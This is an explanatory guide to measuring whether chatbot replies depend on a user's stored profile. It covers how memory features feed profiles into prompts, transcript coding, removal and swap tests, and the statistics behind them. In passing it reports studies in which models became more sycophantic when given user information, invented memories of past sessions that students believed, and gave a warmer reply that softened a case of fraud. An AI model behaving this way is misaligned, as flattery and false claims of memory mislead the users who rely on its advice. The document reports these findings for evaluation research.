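# How to test whether a chatbot's replies depend on the user's stored profile

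## What it means for a reply to depend on a user's profile

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini store information about their users and draw on it in later conversations, a practice known as personalisation. For example, a user who mentions in March that she is vegetarian can ask for recipes in June and expect vegetarian ones. A user's profile is all the information stored about her, which may include stated preferences, lasting traits, facts about her family and summaries that software has written from her old chats.

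It is hard to tell whether a reply draws on the profile just by reading it. Some replies sound personal even though anyone who asked the same question would have got them. In other cases, the profile does change the advice and leaves the user worse off. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of dependence, which is easier to understand after seeing how the model receives a profile.

### How a profile reaches the model

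A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, retains nothing between conversations. It works from its prompt, or context, which contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Researchers have experimented with retraining a model for each user, but the main consumer chatbots personalise by adding text to the prompt.

The clearest case is custom instructions, which users write themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, they apply to all chats immediately and can be up to 1,500 characters long on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. Programmers who use OpenAI's models directly get a similar effect with a system message, a block of standing instructions in the prompt. Researchers can imitate a profile the same way.

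Saved memories are short notes that the chatbot keeps, either because the user asked it to or because the software classified the detail as useful. When OpenAI introduced them, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that the model had a tool named "bio", and that whatever it wrote with this tool appeared as text in its context in later conversations.

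Some chatbots summarize a user's past chats without being asked. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across a user's chats and keeps an updated summary of them. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, got ChatGPT to print its summary of him, which included his home town, his programming languages, his fondness for pelicans and the average length of his messages. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, he concluded that the software inserts this summary into every new chat. OpenAI, in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, compares the feature to custom instructions and says the software may add relevant information from old conversations to new ones. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around this process in 2026. Anthropic's older system wrote one summary of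 a user's chats every 24 hours, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the current system saves separate topics as the user chats.

The last form is the retrieved passage. The software searches old chats, emails or files and copies what looks relevant into the prompt. Claude's searches of past chats appear on screen as they happen. Venkatachary (2026) of Google explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos often exceed what Gemini can take in at once by orders of magnitude, so the system selects and condenses pieces of them, which he calls context packing. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the added context is likely to improve the response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

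An outsider therefore seldom knows exactly what profile text the model received. ChatGPT lists sources under some replies, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit factors that shaped the reply and that the memory summary users can see is also incomplete. Many researchers avoid this problem by assembling the prompt themselves. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to a model with no user information, with a profile added to the question, with retrieved passages placed before it, and with both. They know every word the model received, but their method doesn't test the company's own system for deciding what to store and when to use it.

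### One question, three replies

Take an invented user, Ruth. Her profile records that she becomes anxious when given detailed money information, that she prefers small steps, and that she supports a parent. She asks whether she should leave her salaried job and go freelance. A generic reply might run:

> Add up your monthly costs and save enough to cover six months. Then compare your likely freelance income with your salary after tax, pension and insurance. If that income would still be enough in a bad year, set a date and hand in your notice.

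A second reply names her anxiety and then gives the same advice:

> I know money details can make you anxious, so take this at your own pace. Add up your monthly costs and save six months of them. Then compare your likely freelance income with your salary after tax, pension and insurance. If the figures hold up in a bad year, set a date and hand in your notice.

In a third reply the plan itself is different:

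> I'd keep the job for now, since your parent relies on your income too. You could try one small freelance project on a weekend this month. The only figure you need for now is how much you spend on your parent each month. Once you have it, we can look at the next one.

Recognition means that the reply correctly names or describes the user's trait. Integration means that the trait changes the substance or manner of the advice in a way that suits the user. The reply that opens with Ruth's anxiety shows recognition without integration, because removing the sentence about money details would not change the plan. The reply about the weekend project never mentions her anxiety, but it shows integration by asking her for one figure where the others ask for half a dozen.

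Some real replies mention a user's profile without adapting to it. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, call this mechanical attribute invocation and give the example of a reply that opens with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then adapts nothing. OpenAI published an example closer to integration, a pair of ChatGPT replies to a request for a Singapore itinerary, one written without memory and one with it. The reply with memory listed the user's known tastes, but it also moved a day to the wildlife parks and steered the first dinner away from the crowded food halls because the user dislikes cramped seating. OpenAI chose the pair to advertise the feature, so it shows that integration can happen but not how often.

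### Defining dependence

To tell whether the advice in Ruth's third reply came from her profile, we need to know what the model would have written if her profile had been different and everything else the same. Reading the reply isn't enough, because a cautious model might tell everyone to keep the job and try a weekend project.

Chance complicates the comparison. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt produces different replies on different runs, and two replies that differ prove little. The thing to compare is the whole spread of replies the model might give. Write *q* for the question, *h* for the conversation so far, *u* for the user's profile and *y* for a reply. Then p(y | q, h, u) is the probability that the model produces reply *y* when it has all three. The reply depends on the profile if

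p(y | q, h, u) ≠ p(y | q, h)

with *q* and *h* identical on both sides. Taken literally this is a very weak condition, because almost any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities a little. In practice researchers pick a feature of the reply, such as whether it proposes a small first step, and ask whether the profile changes how often that feature appears by more than chance would.

Even a large difference may have nothing to do with Ruth in particular. The presence of any profile at all might prompt the model to write more warmly, or to begin with "in your situation". So there is a further condition. Let *u′* be the profile of another user, Paul, who has a year's savings and nobody to support, and who likes to see every number. The dependence is specific to Ruth if it is also true that

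p(y | q, h, u) ≠ p(y | q, h, u′)

The choice of Paul matters because a good adviser would give similar replies to two users who both supported a parent and preferred small steps. If Paul had shared those traits, finding no difference between the replies would not indicate a fault in the system.

A generic cue is anything other than the contents of the user's own profile that can make a reply seem personal. The mere presence of a profile is one, and so is the wording of the question. If Ruth writes "I'm scared to even ask this", the model may reply gently whatever her profile contains. Stereotypes are also generic cues, as when a model answers a woman's question about her career as if she had children.

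### Why dependence is not enough

A single reply can suit Ruth by luck, even if it doesn't depend on her profile. But Ruth and Paul need different answers to the same question, and a chatbot that ignores their profiles will give them the same answer, which will fit at least one of them badly. When users' needs conflict, a chatbot can give all of them good advice only if its replies depend on their profiles.

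A reply can easily depend on the profile and still be bad advice. Suppose the model reads that money details make Ruth anxious and tells her to forget the figures and follow her heart. The profile caused that reply, but it is worse than the generic advice because she still has to know whether she can pay her parent's bills. Most real cases are more trivial. Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture with a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in it. ChatGPT told him it had added the sign because he had mentioned being there. Venkatachary's list of Gemini's known faults includes planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops for a user who happens to like them.

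Wang and colleagues measured this sort of damage in 13 models. When given user information, the models included irrelevant personal details, offered a narrower range of options and were more inclined to agree with the user. Performance on these three measures worsened by an average of 46, 42 and 62 per cent respectively. The researchers chose questions that a model can answer without knowing the user, so the figures describe overuse of a profile and have little bearing on questions like Ruth's.

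Often a reply should not depend on the user's profile at all. When Zhang and colleagues asked people which of a user's attributes should affect the reply to a given request, each annotator picked only about 20 per cent of them, while language models picked 40 to 60 per cent. When the team later gave models only the attributes that most annotators had judged relevant, people still rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised replies as equal to or worse than generic ones. The raters were three annotators judging on behalf of strangers, so the users themselves might have scored the replies differently. Still, a model can have the relevant facts in its prompt and fail to use them to improve its reply.

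### From storage to fitting use

Before her profile can improve Ruth's advice, it has to get through a chain of steps, and different kinds of study test different links.

| Link | How it could fail for Ruth | Studies that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The system never saves the note about her anxiety | Checks of what a system extracts from old chats |
| Delivery | The note exists, but the software leaves it out of this prompt | Tests of which stored facts a system selects for a question |
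| Understanding | The model takes "supports a parent" to mean moral support | Direct questions about what the system knows |
| Application | The model can state her preferences and gives the generic plan anyway | Removal tests (reply with and without the profile) and swap tests (her profile against Paul's) |
| Fitting application | The model hides figures she needs | Ratings by people or by another language model |

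Many-turn simulations, field studies with real users and close reading of transcripts each cover several links at once. This makes them closer to ordinary use, but it also makes a failure harder to locate.

A chatbot may be designed not to store some facts about a user. Anthropic states that Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health unless the user opts in. Ruth's anxiety might well count as health and her parent as everyday context, in which case Claude would remember her parent but not her anxiety. A swap test that writes her full profile directly into the prompt would not reveal this omission.

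Getting the relevant stored facts to the model is hard for a user like Ruth because many systems retrieve facts by their similarity to the question, and hers doesn't mention anxiety or parents. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of retrieval with the majority view of their annotators, using F1, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. Matching by shared words scored 0.24, and matching by similarity of meaning scored 0.38. The best language model they tried without special training scored only 0.52.

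*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests the same preference twice to separate remembering it from acting on it. One test asks the system directly about the preference, and the other sets a task where the preference should matter but doesn't mention it. Systems often passed the first test and failed the second. In the paper's example, a chatbot has stored a user's peanut allergy but later recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. If the system retrieves passages from the user's history, it may fail the second test because the model never received the stored note, not because the model failed to apply it. A request for a Thai dish resembles the note less than a direct question about allergies does, so the software is less likely to find the note. Putting the whole history in the prompt for both tests removes this ambiguity.

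### Leakage in long conversations

All of this is simplest for a single question in a fresh chat. In a long conversation, profile information also reaches the model by other routes, which is called leakage. One route is the user's own messages. The allergy in the pad thai example first came up in an email the user wanted polished, and Ruth might mention her mother's rent while asking about something else. Another route is stored copies. To remove a remembered fact from ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to clear it from the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. A tester who deletes only the saved note has therefore not removed the profile.

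The profile's influence through the chatbot's earlier replies is the hardest to remove. Suppose Ruth is twenty messages into a conversation, and the model proposed a weekend project near the start because of her profile. If a researcher now deletes the profile and asks for the next reply, the model may well keep suggesting small steps, since the conversation is already full of them. With *h* held fixed, p(y | q, h, u) and p(y | q, h) are then almost the same, and the profile appears to have no effect even though it shaped the whole conversation. The researcher could instead rerun the conversation from the beginning without the profile. But then Ruth would be answering different replies, so her messages would change, and the two conversations would soon differ in much more than the profile.

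## Case studies: what close reading of transcripts can show

Long conversations are hard to rerun under controlled conditions, but anyone who has the transcript and the user's profile can compare them. Several studies of chatbots rely on this kind of close reading. It is a good way to find out how chatbots go wrong, but it can't reliably show whether a profile caused a particular reply.

### Coding a conversation

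Reading works best with a fixed procedure. The reader first lists the items in the profile, then goes through the user's messages without looking at the replies and marks every point where an item should affect the answer. The marking comes first because a reader who has seen a fluent reply may assume that whatever it left out was unimportant. Finally, the reader goes through the replies and codes each marked item by whether the reply ignores it, names it, or changes the advice because of it.

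Suppose Ruth has received a £4,000 bonus. As before, her profile records that detailed money information makes her anxious, that she prefers small steps, and that she supports a parent. She asks what to do with the money. The chatbot says that someone who supports a parent should be careful, and recommends putting 60 per cent into savings, 30 per cent towards debts and 10 per cent into shares. She asks how large her savings should be. The chatbot tells her to count her parent's bills as well as her own, since she would still have to pay both if she lost her job, and works out totals for three, six and nine months. Ruth writes that the numbers are making her head spin. The chatbot tells her to forget the totals and move £50 into a savings account this week. Finally, she asks for a thank-you note to her manager, and the draft mentions how much the bonus will help her parent.

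| Ruth's message | Supports a parent | Anxious about money details | Prefers small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do with the bonus | Named | Ignored | Ignored |
| How much to save | Changed the advice | Ignored | Not relevant |
| The numbers are too much | Not relevant | Changed the advice? | Changed the advice? |
| Thank-you note | Used, though not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |

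When the advice seems to have changed, the next question is whether the same sentence would suit most users. Most people don't pay a parent's bills, so the advice to count them probably came from the profile. But moving £50 into savings this week would suit almost anyone, so that advice may not have. Ruth had also just complained about the numbers, so a chatbot with no profile might have dropped them too. These two changes are therefore marked with question marks.

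The thank-you note doesn't fit any of the three codes, because the parent was irrelevant to the request. It is a small case of over-personalisation that a reader who checked only the marked items would miss.

### Twenty-one people with money problems

For *ChatGPT, Help! I Am in Financial Trouble*, Schlosky, Karadas and Raskie (2024) wrote 21 short cases about people with money problems and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to advise each person. They printed the replies word for word with their own assessments, and Raskie is a practising financial planner. Each prompt included the facts about the person, so the cases test whether the model correctly interprets and applies the information it is given, but not whether a system stores or retrieves that information.

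The researchers found the advice helpful but generic. James, for example, has $100,000 in the bank. The reply mentions this sum and tells him to set part of it aside as an emergency fund, but the researchers point out that the money already serves as one. Hank can't save for retirement out of his pay because of his daughter's medical bills. The reply mentions her condition but still tells him to put money into a retirement account. Mark lives rent-free in a house his parents own, but the reply tells him to budget for housing.

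Because all the replies are published, readers can also check who else got the same advice. ChatGPT recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' living expenses to James, to a family taking home more than $500,000 a year, and to Mark, who had just won $750,000 in a lottery. The advice may be sound for all of them, but it is not evidence that the replies depended on their circumstances.

In a second round, Schlosky and Raskie (*ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, 2025) gave the same cases to the newer GPT-4o. They entered each case once as written and once after a paragraph telling ChatGPT that it was a very competent financial adviser whom clients praised as trustworthy and friendly. The added paragraph made the replies warmer and often better organised.

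The warmer reply did little to help Howard, who has cancer, has spent his savings on treatment and may lose his home. The researchers thought it showed a good deal of sympathy, while the plain reply blamed him for his situation. But neither gave him a clear course of action, and emotional support came last among the recommendations. They called the result "a false sense of compassion". Raskie said in Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) that the empathy in some replies "felt artificial, almost like false empathy". The warmer reply was arguably worse than the plain one in the case of Hank, who had taken $5 million by secretly overcharging customers. The plain reply was clear that this was illegal, but the warmer one said only that it "could be considered embezzlement".

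Two experts made these judgements, and other raters might have been kinder (a later section covers how well raters agree). The comparison also provides little evidence about profiles, because the researchers changed the description of the adviser and left Howard's details alone. The difference in tone therefore can't show whether his illness affected the advice. When the researchers tried seven of the cases on GPT-5, the arithmetic improved and the advice stayed much the same. All three models are now old, so the cases are more useful as a list of mistakes to look for than as a measure of how often current chatbots make them.

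Expert readers can miss details too. In one case, a couple called Sam and Julie find $500,000 in cash behind a wall of their new house. Schlosky and Raskie criticise both GPT-4o replies for bringing up children's education because, they say, the case never mentions children or plans to have them. But the full case, printed in the first study, says that the couple moved in "to start their family". The model may have picked up a detail that the assessors had forgotten. A written list of profile items would have helped them.

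### Three political personas

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) came closer to testing dependence by asking ChatGPT the same questions on behalf of different users. They invented one user with opinions typical of Republican voters in the United States and another with opinions typical of Democrats. Each profile contained four opinions, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and did not name a party. A third, neutral user had no profile. The researchers gave ChatGPT each profile in two ways, as custom instructions and as saved memories, so with the neutral user they had five sets of answers to compare.

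ChatGPT saved no memories when the researchers repeated the statements ten times, so they began discussing the issues with it. After 20 messages against diversity programmes, it still hadn't saved the Republican user's opposition, and they had to tell it to remember. The saved text also differed from the custom instructions. The Democratic user's instruction on abortion was a single sentence, but the saved memory was a paragraph of arguments. Any difference between the results for memories and custom instructions could therefore come from what the profile contained rather than how it reached the model.

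The researchers then asked eight questions, each in a new chat, on topics such as the world's biggest problems and the effects of climate change. Some answers differed a great deal. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT gave the Republican user with custom instructions a list that included border barriers and local school choice. The Democratic user's list included automatic voter registration and clean energy. Neither profile mentioned any of these subjects. The answers about climate change and recent science were much alike.

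The researchers also calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of answers, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. It ranges from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical vocabularies. Answers to the Republican and Democratic users had an average similarity of 0.24, whether the opinions came from memory or from custom instructions. The two sets of answers to the Republican user averaged 0.23 with each other, so by this measure they were no more alike than answers to users from opposing parties.

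Chance may explain part of this. When the researchers asked the news question from the same accounts on two different days, they got mostly different stories. They repeated only the news and science questions, so it is unknown how much two answers to the same user would have varied on the other six. The measure is also crude, because two answers that both call for tighter borders will get a low score if they use different words. A reader would see that they agree.

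The political slant appeared in several answers and with both methods, so the profiles probably had some effect. But readers can easily see a slant in an answer when they know who it was for. A stricter reader would hide the labels and try to guess which user received each answer.

### Why users' impressions mislead

Users may call a chatbot's replies generic either because it has no profile of them or because it has one and ignores it. Thu and Kocaballi (2025), in *From Prompting to Partnering*, interviewed eight people after they had asked ChatGPT questions inside and outside their own fields. Most found the replies generic, especially when they wanted advice that took account of their situation, such as a personal workout programme. Several wanted a profile where they could record their profession or their diet. Seven of the eight were using GPT-3.5, and one complained that preferences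 from one conversation didn't carry over to the next, so the complaint in this study was mainly that ChatGPT lacked the information.

Users can also believe that a chatbot remembers them when it doesn't. In *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026), 38 university students did cognitive behavioural therapy exercises over 15 days. Twelve used a chatbot, 14 used a small robot that spoke replies from the same model, and 12 filled in worksheets. The software kept nothing between sessions, yet in interviews afterwards some of the chatbot and robot users believed that it remembered their earlier conversations. The model had sometimes invented such memories, and the robot made remarks like "Let's talk about this next time". The researchers don't report how many students believed it. The study took place in the last two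 weeks of the semester, when a made-up reference to earlier worries about exams would have fitted most of the group.

Other students in the study called the advice generic, and one said that the robot "always suggested to calm down". The chatbot users gradually learned that more detailed messages got more relevant replies. Those replies were personal in a sense, but they didn't depend on a profile.

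People readily accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later he gave each student a personality sketch with their name on it and asked them to rate, from 0 to 5, how well it revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four of them gave it a 4 or a 5, although every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them taken from an astrology book. One of the statements, "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", seemed true to 38 of the 39 students.

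The students were even less critical of the test. One of them accepted only five of the statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a sketch as a whole than when they judge each statement, which is a good reason to code a transcript item by item. Item-by-item coding isn't enough, though, because the students accepted about ten of the 13 statements on average even when judging them one at a time. Forer argued that a fair test needs a variety of statements that distinguish one person from another. If a chatbot tells Ruth that she values security and sometimes doubts her decisions, she may well find it perceptive, but Paul would too if it told him the same thing.

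Flattery seems to make people more likely to mistake a generic reply for a personalised one. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people rated fictitious predictions from an AI as more valid and more personalised when the predictions were positive. Stereotypes can have a similar effect. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes research in which an AI suggested riskier financial moves for men than for women. A cautious woman who received a cautious plan might think it was tailored to her.

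Familiarity with a chatbot can also affect users' impressions of it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier sessions, some a version that had their answers to a long questionnaire, and some a version with no personal information. Personalisation had some effect on how people sought advice and shared information, but repeated use contributed more than personalisation to their feeling that the chatbot was useful and that they were close to it.

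### What reading is good for

Reading transcripts can turn up failures that nobody thought to measure. Before their main trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and read the conversations to check that the chatbot was using its personal information as intended. They found no major problem with that, but noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, which a score for profile use would probably not have shown. They rewrote the model's instructions for all three versions.

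Reading transcripts also helps check the scores. Suppose a program measures personalisation by counting the profile items that a reply mentions. It would credit the thank-you note, and it would credit Ruth's first reply for "someone who supports a parent", although the percentages that follow are stock advice. It would give no credit to a reply that advised her to keep the whole bonus easily accessible in case her parent needed it, but didn't mention the parent. Someone who had read twenty or thirty transcripts would soon see that the program was counting recognition and missing integration.

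A transcript can't show what the chatbot would have written for somebody else, so it can't by itself establish that a reply depended on the user's profile. A distinctive detail can still be strong evidence. Willison's request for a picture of his dog didn't mention Half Moon Bay, so the sign with that name on it almost certainly came from his stored history. But most advice contains no such detail. Ruth's £50 could have come from her preference for small steps, her complaint about the numbers, or a general tendency of the model. Reading the reply more closely won't show which, so someone has to generate the replies she would have received without her profile.

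## How removal and swap tests work

A researcher can test whether Ruth's advice came from her profile by asking the model her question many times, each in a fresh chat, and changing only the profile. Researchers call each version of the prompt a condition. A difference in replies between two conditions usually has several possible explanations, so most experiments need more than two conditions.

The method is older than today's chatbots. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) damaged the history of a conversation in ten ways, for example by dropping messages, reversing their order or shuffling the words inside them. It then measured how much the damage lowered the probability that the model assigned to a reference reply. The paper assumed that if destroying information makes little difference, the model makes little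 use of it. In one example, the greeting "Good afternoon! Can I help you?" became "I afternoon help you Good?! Can", with the rest of the conversation scrambled in the same way, and the model still gave its original answer, "How much is it?" Most of the damage had little effect on these models. They were tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots now, but the same reasoning applies to profiles.

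### What each condition rules out

The simplest test is to remove the profile and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model proposes the same plan just as often without the profile, Ruth was getting generic advice. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a user's history a model needs. Their prompt with no history kept the same instructions and even the markers that would have surrounded the history. If they had deleted those instructions and markers too, a change in the replies might have come from the missing instructions.

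A profile also makes the prompt longer, which can change the replies whatever the profile contains. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that some models became more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that didn't come from the user. A length control accounts for this by replacing the profile with irrelevant text of the same length. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a fixed series of unrelated questions and answers about maths, science and coding. It was 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the same length as the personal conversations used in other conditions. In some conditions they also put it between the profile and the question, to test whether the profile still affected the replies when it was further from the question.

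Irrelevant text may itself affect the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often models agreed with users they should have corrected, and the technical conversation made this slightly less common. A personal conversation therefore looks a little more harmful when compared with the technical one than with an empty prompt, so it helps to report both comparisons.

The model might also be more careful with anyone it has information about. A swap test checks for this by replacing the user's profile in the prompt with someone else's. If Ruth gets the same advice with Paul's profile as with her own, the details in her profile didn't affect the advice.

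Swapping profiles can change how relevant the profile is to the topic, as well as whose it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each test message to tempt one invented user, so that user's profile was more likely to bear on the topic than a stranger's. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) separated these effects by giving a model either the user's own past records or other people's, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the request. Other people's similar records helped less than the user's own, so the topic alone didn't explain the benefit. The researchers searched about the same number of records in both cases, because a search through everybody's records would otherwise have found closer matches.

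The choice of the other user matters too. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) tested a system that predicted which reply in an online debate had changed a user's mind, replacing the user's history with those of more and less similar people. Surprisingly, the histories of similar people harmed its predictions most. The researchers suggest that people with similar histories may still be persuaded by very different replies, so the system confidently applied the wrong preferences. With a very different person's history, it fell back on general knowledge. The system had been partly retrained on each user's history, so the same may not hold for a profile in a prompt. Still, a swap test with only one other user is unreliable. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 questions on which a model had agreed with the user too readily, each under 20 conditions. They called the behaviour generic if at least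 75 per cent of the profiles produced it, and specific to the profile if no more than 25 per cent did.

An inversion test changes even less. The researcher rewrites one line of Ruth's profile to say she enjoys detailed money information instead of becoming anxious about it. The length and topic stay the same, so if the advice reverses, the model must have responded to the line's meaning and not just to the mention of money. Some traits are hard to invert because they have more than one opposite. The opposite of supporting a parent could be supporting nobody or living on a parent's money, and the two would call for different advice.

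Swap and inversion tests can seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues classed 57.8 per cent of their cases as generic, yet when they inverted users' preferences, 94.8 per cent of replies switched to the opposite side. Both results make sense if the model sides with whoever is asking, because almost any profile then leads to agreement, but the profile determines what the model agrees with. Whether a behaviour counts as profile-dependent can therefore depend on how the researcher describes it.

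The last kind of test removes one item at a time to find out which ones matter. It can miss items that have the same effect. Suppose Ruth's anxiety and her preference for small steps would each be enough to make the model suggest a cautious plan. Removing either one leaves the other, so neither appears to matter. Adding each item alone to an empty profile would reveal this, as would testing all eight combinations of her three items. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical for longer profiles. Wang and colleagues' profiles had ten attributes, which makes 1,024 combinations.

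### A worked example

Suppose a researcher takes Ruth's question about going freelance, asks it 40 times in each of four conditions, and counts the replies that propose a trial period before she resigns. Paul, as before, is confident about money and has nobody to support. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Replies proposing a trial period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 12 of 40 | 30% |
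| Irrelevant text as long as Ruth's profile | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |
| Paul's profile | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Ruth's profile | 26 of 40 | 65% |

The removal test's gain of 35 percentage points overstates personalisation, because only 10 of those points are specific to Ruth. The irrelevant text accounts for 2.5 points, and Paul's profile for another 22.5.

The 22.5 points have at least two possible explanations. The model may suggest a trial whenever it has a user's profile, whatever the profile says. Or something specific to Paul's profile may prompt the suggestion, since a man who likes to see every number might want a few months of real income figures before he decides. In that case both profiles raise the rate for different reasons, and subtracting Paul's rate from Ruth's understates the effect of Ruth's profile. Reading the replies and testing several more users' profiles would help to settle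 this.

The 10 points may also be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a share *p* comes from *n* independent replies, its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 7.5 points for Ruth's profile and 7.9 for Paul's. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 10.9 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 21 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points in Paul's favour to 31 in Ruth's. The removal gain has a similar margin, but the gain is 35 points, so its interval stays well above zero. The researcher can conclude that the profile changed the advice, but not that it mattered whose profile it was.

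How many replies would settle the matter? Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power, meaning that they would detect a real difference of the size they care about four times out of five. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, uses the usual approximation for two shares. In each condition the researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

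where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 95 per cent interval and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. With shares of 65 and 55 per cent, this comes to about 370 replies per condition. An experiment with 40 would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,500.

Testing many conditions or features makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 20 comparisons with no real effect will produce one false alarm on average. The *evalci* library therefore adjusts its results for every comparison the researcher could have made, including those left out of the report.

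### Why one reply is not enough

Suppose the chatbot's true rate of proposing a trial is 65 per cent with Ruth's profile and 55 per cent with Paul's, and the researcher generates one reply with each. A little over half the time, both replies will propose a trial or neither will. About one time in five, only the reply with Paul's profile will propose one, which would wrongly suggest that the chatbot proposes trials more often with his profile than with Ruth's.

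To reduce chance variation, it is better to generate more replies at the temperature users get than to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Miller advises against lowering it unless the low temperature is what the researcher wants to study. In the simplest case, where the reply is a single word, a model at temperature zero always gives the more likely answer. If it had given a particular answer 55 per cent of the time in one condition and 65 per cent in the other, both rates would become 100 and the difference would be hidden. Rates of 30 and 65 would become 0 and 100, which exaggerates the difference. The effect on longer replies is less simple, but a low temperature can still distort the comparison.

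Collecting more replies to Ruth's question gives a more precise estimate of how her profile affects the replies to that question. Even 10,000 replies would not show how the model uses her profile when she asks about a pension, or how it uses anyone else's profile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from getting different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated replies reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

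Miller's formulas show how much this matters. With *n* questions and *K* replies to each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

(V + W/K) / n

where *V* is the variance between questions in how often the feature appears and *W* is the average variance among replies to the same question. Take Miller's illustrative case, in which the rates for different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, so that *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. A researcher who can afford 400 replies and spends them on 10 questions gets a standard error of about 9 points. Spending them on 400 questions, with one reply to each, brings it down to 2.5.

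The researcher should also ask the same questions in every condition and calculate the difference between conditions for each question, because some questions invite cautious advice whoever is asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with 3,298 messages they wrote for 953 invented users, collecting one reply to each message from each of 14 models in every condition. Questions from the same user are still related, though, and treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. When Miller allowed for related questions in one reading test, the standard error tripled. Liu and colleagues accounted for such relationships by resampling whole users when they calculated confidence intervals.

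### Measuring likelihood instead of counting replies

Liu and colleagues calculated how probable the model found a text the user had written, with and without the user's history, rather than counting features of replies. They did this to train a program to pick useful records from that history, but the calculation amounts to a removal test followed by a swap test.

In one of their tasks, each record in a user's history is a news article with the headline the user wrote for it, and the model has to write a headline for a new article. Let *S* be the list of records in the prompt, and let *y* be the reference reply, here the headline the user really gave the new article. Then ℓ(S) is the average log-probability of the tokens in *y*:

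ℓ(S) = (1/|y|) × Σ log p(yᵣ | y₍earlier₎, x, S)

In this formula |y| is the number of tokens in *y*, yᵣ is the token at position *r*, y₍earlier₎ stands for the tokens before it, and *x* is the new request. Σ means that the log-probabilities of all the tokens are added up, and dividing by |y| stops long texts from scoring worse just because they are long. Sankar and colleagues' measure, perplexity, is the same quantity on another scale. The gain over no profile is

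g(S) = ℓ(S) − ℓ(∅)

where ∅ is the empty profile. If *g* is positive, the history made the user's real headline more probable.

That could happen without any personalisation, because anyone's headlines show the model what a headline looks like. So the researchers take one record *d* out of *S*, call the remaining records *R*, and put a matched record *m* from another person in the gap. The specific value of *d* is

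max(0, ℓ(R + d) − ℓ(R)) − average over *m* of max(0, ℓ(R + m) − ℓ(R))

The first term is what the user's own record adds to the rest of the profile, and the second is what other people's records add in the same place. Each counts as zero if the record does harm. The researchers use three matched records for each *d* and average the result over all the records in *S*. They set the total to zero unless g(S) is positive. Otherwise, a profile that makes things worse could get a positive score because other people's records were even worse.

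Liu and colleagues matched records on the task, the article's content, its relevance to the new request, its length and, when available, its date. They did not match on the headline because users' habits differ there, and matching on it would remove the difference they wanted to measure. They found three acceptable matches for 87.5 per cent of the records and left the rest out of this comparison.

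With the user's own records, *g* averaged 0.041, so each token of the real text became about 4 per cent more probable. With matched records from other people, it averaged 0.024. As in Ruth's example, more than half of the gain didn't depend on whose records were used.

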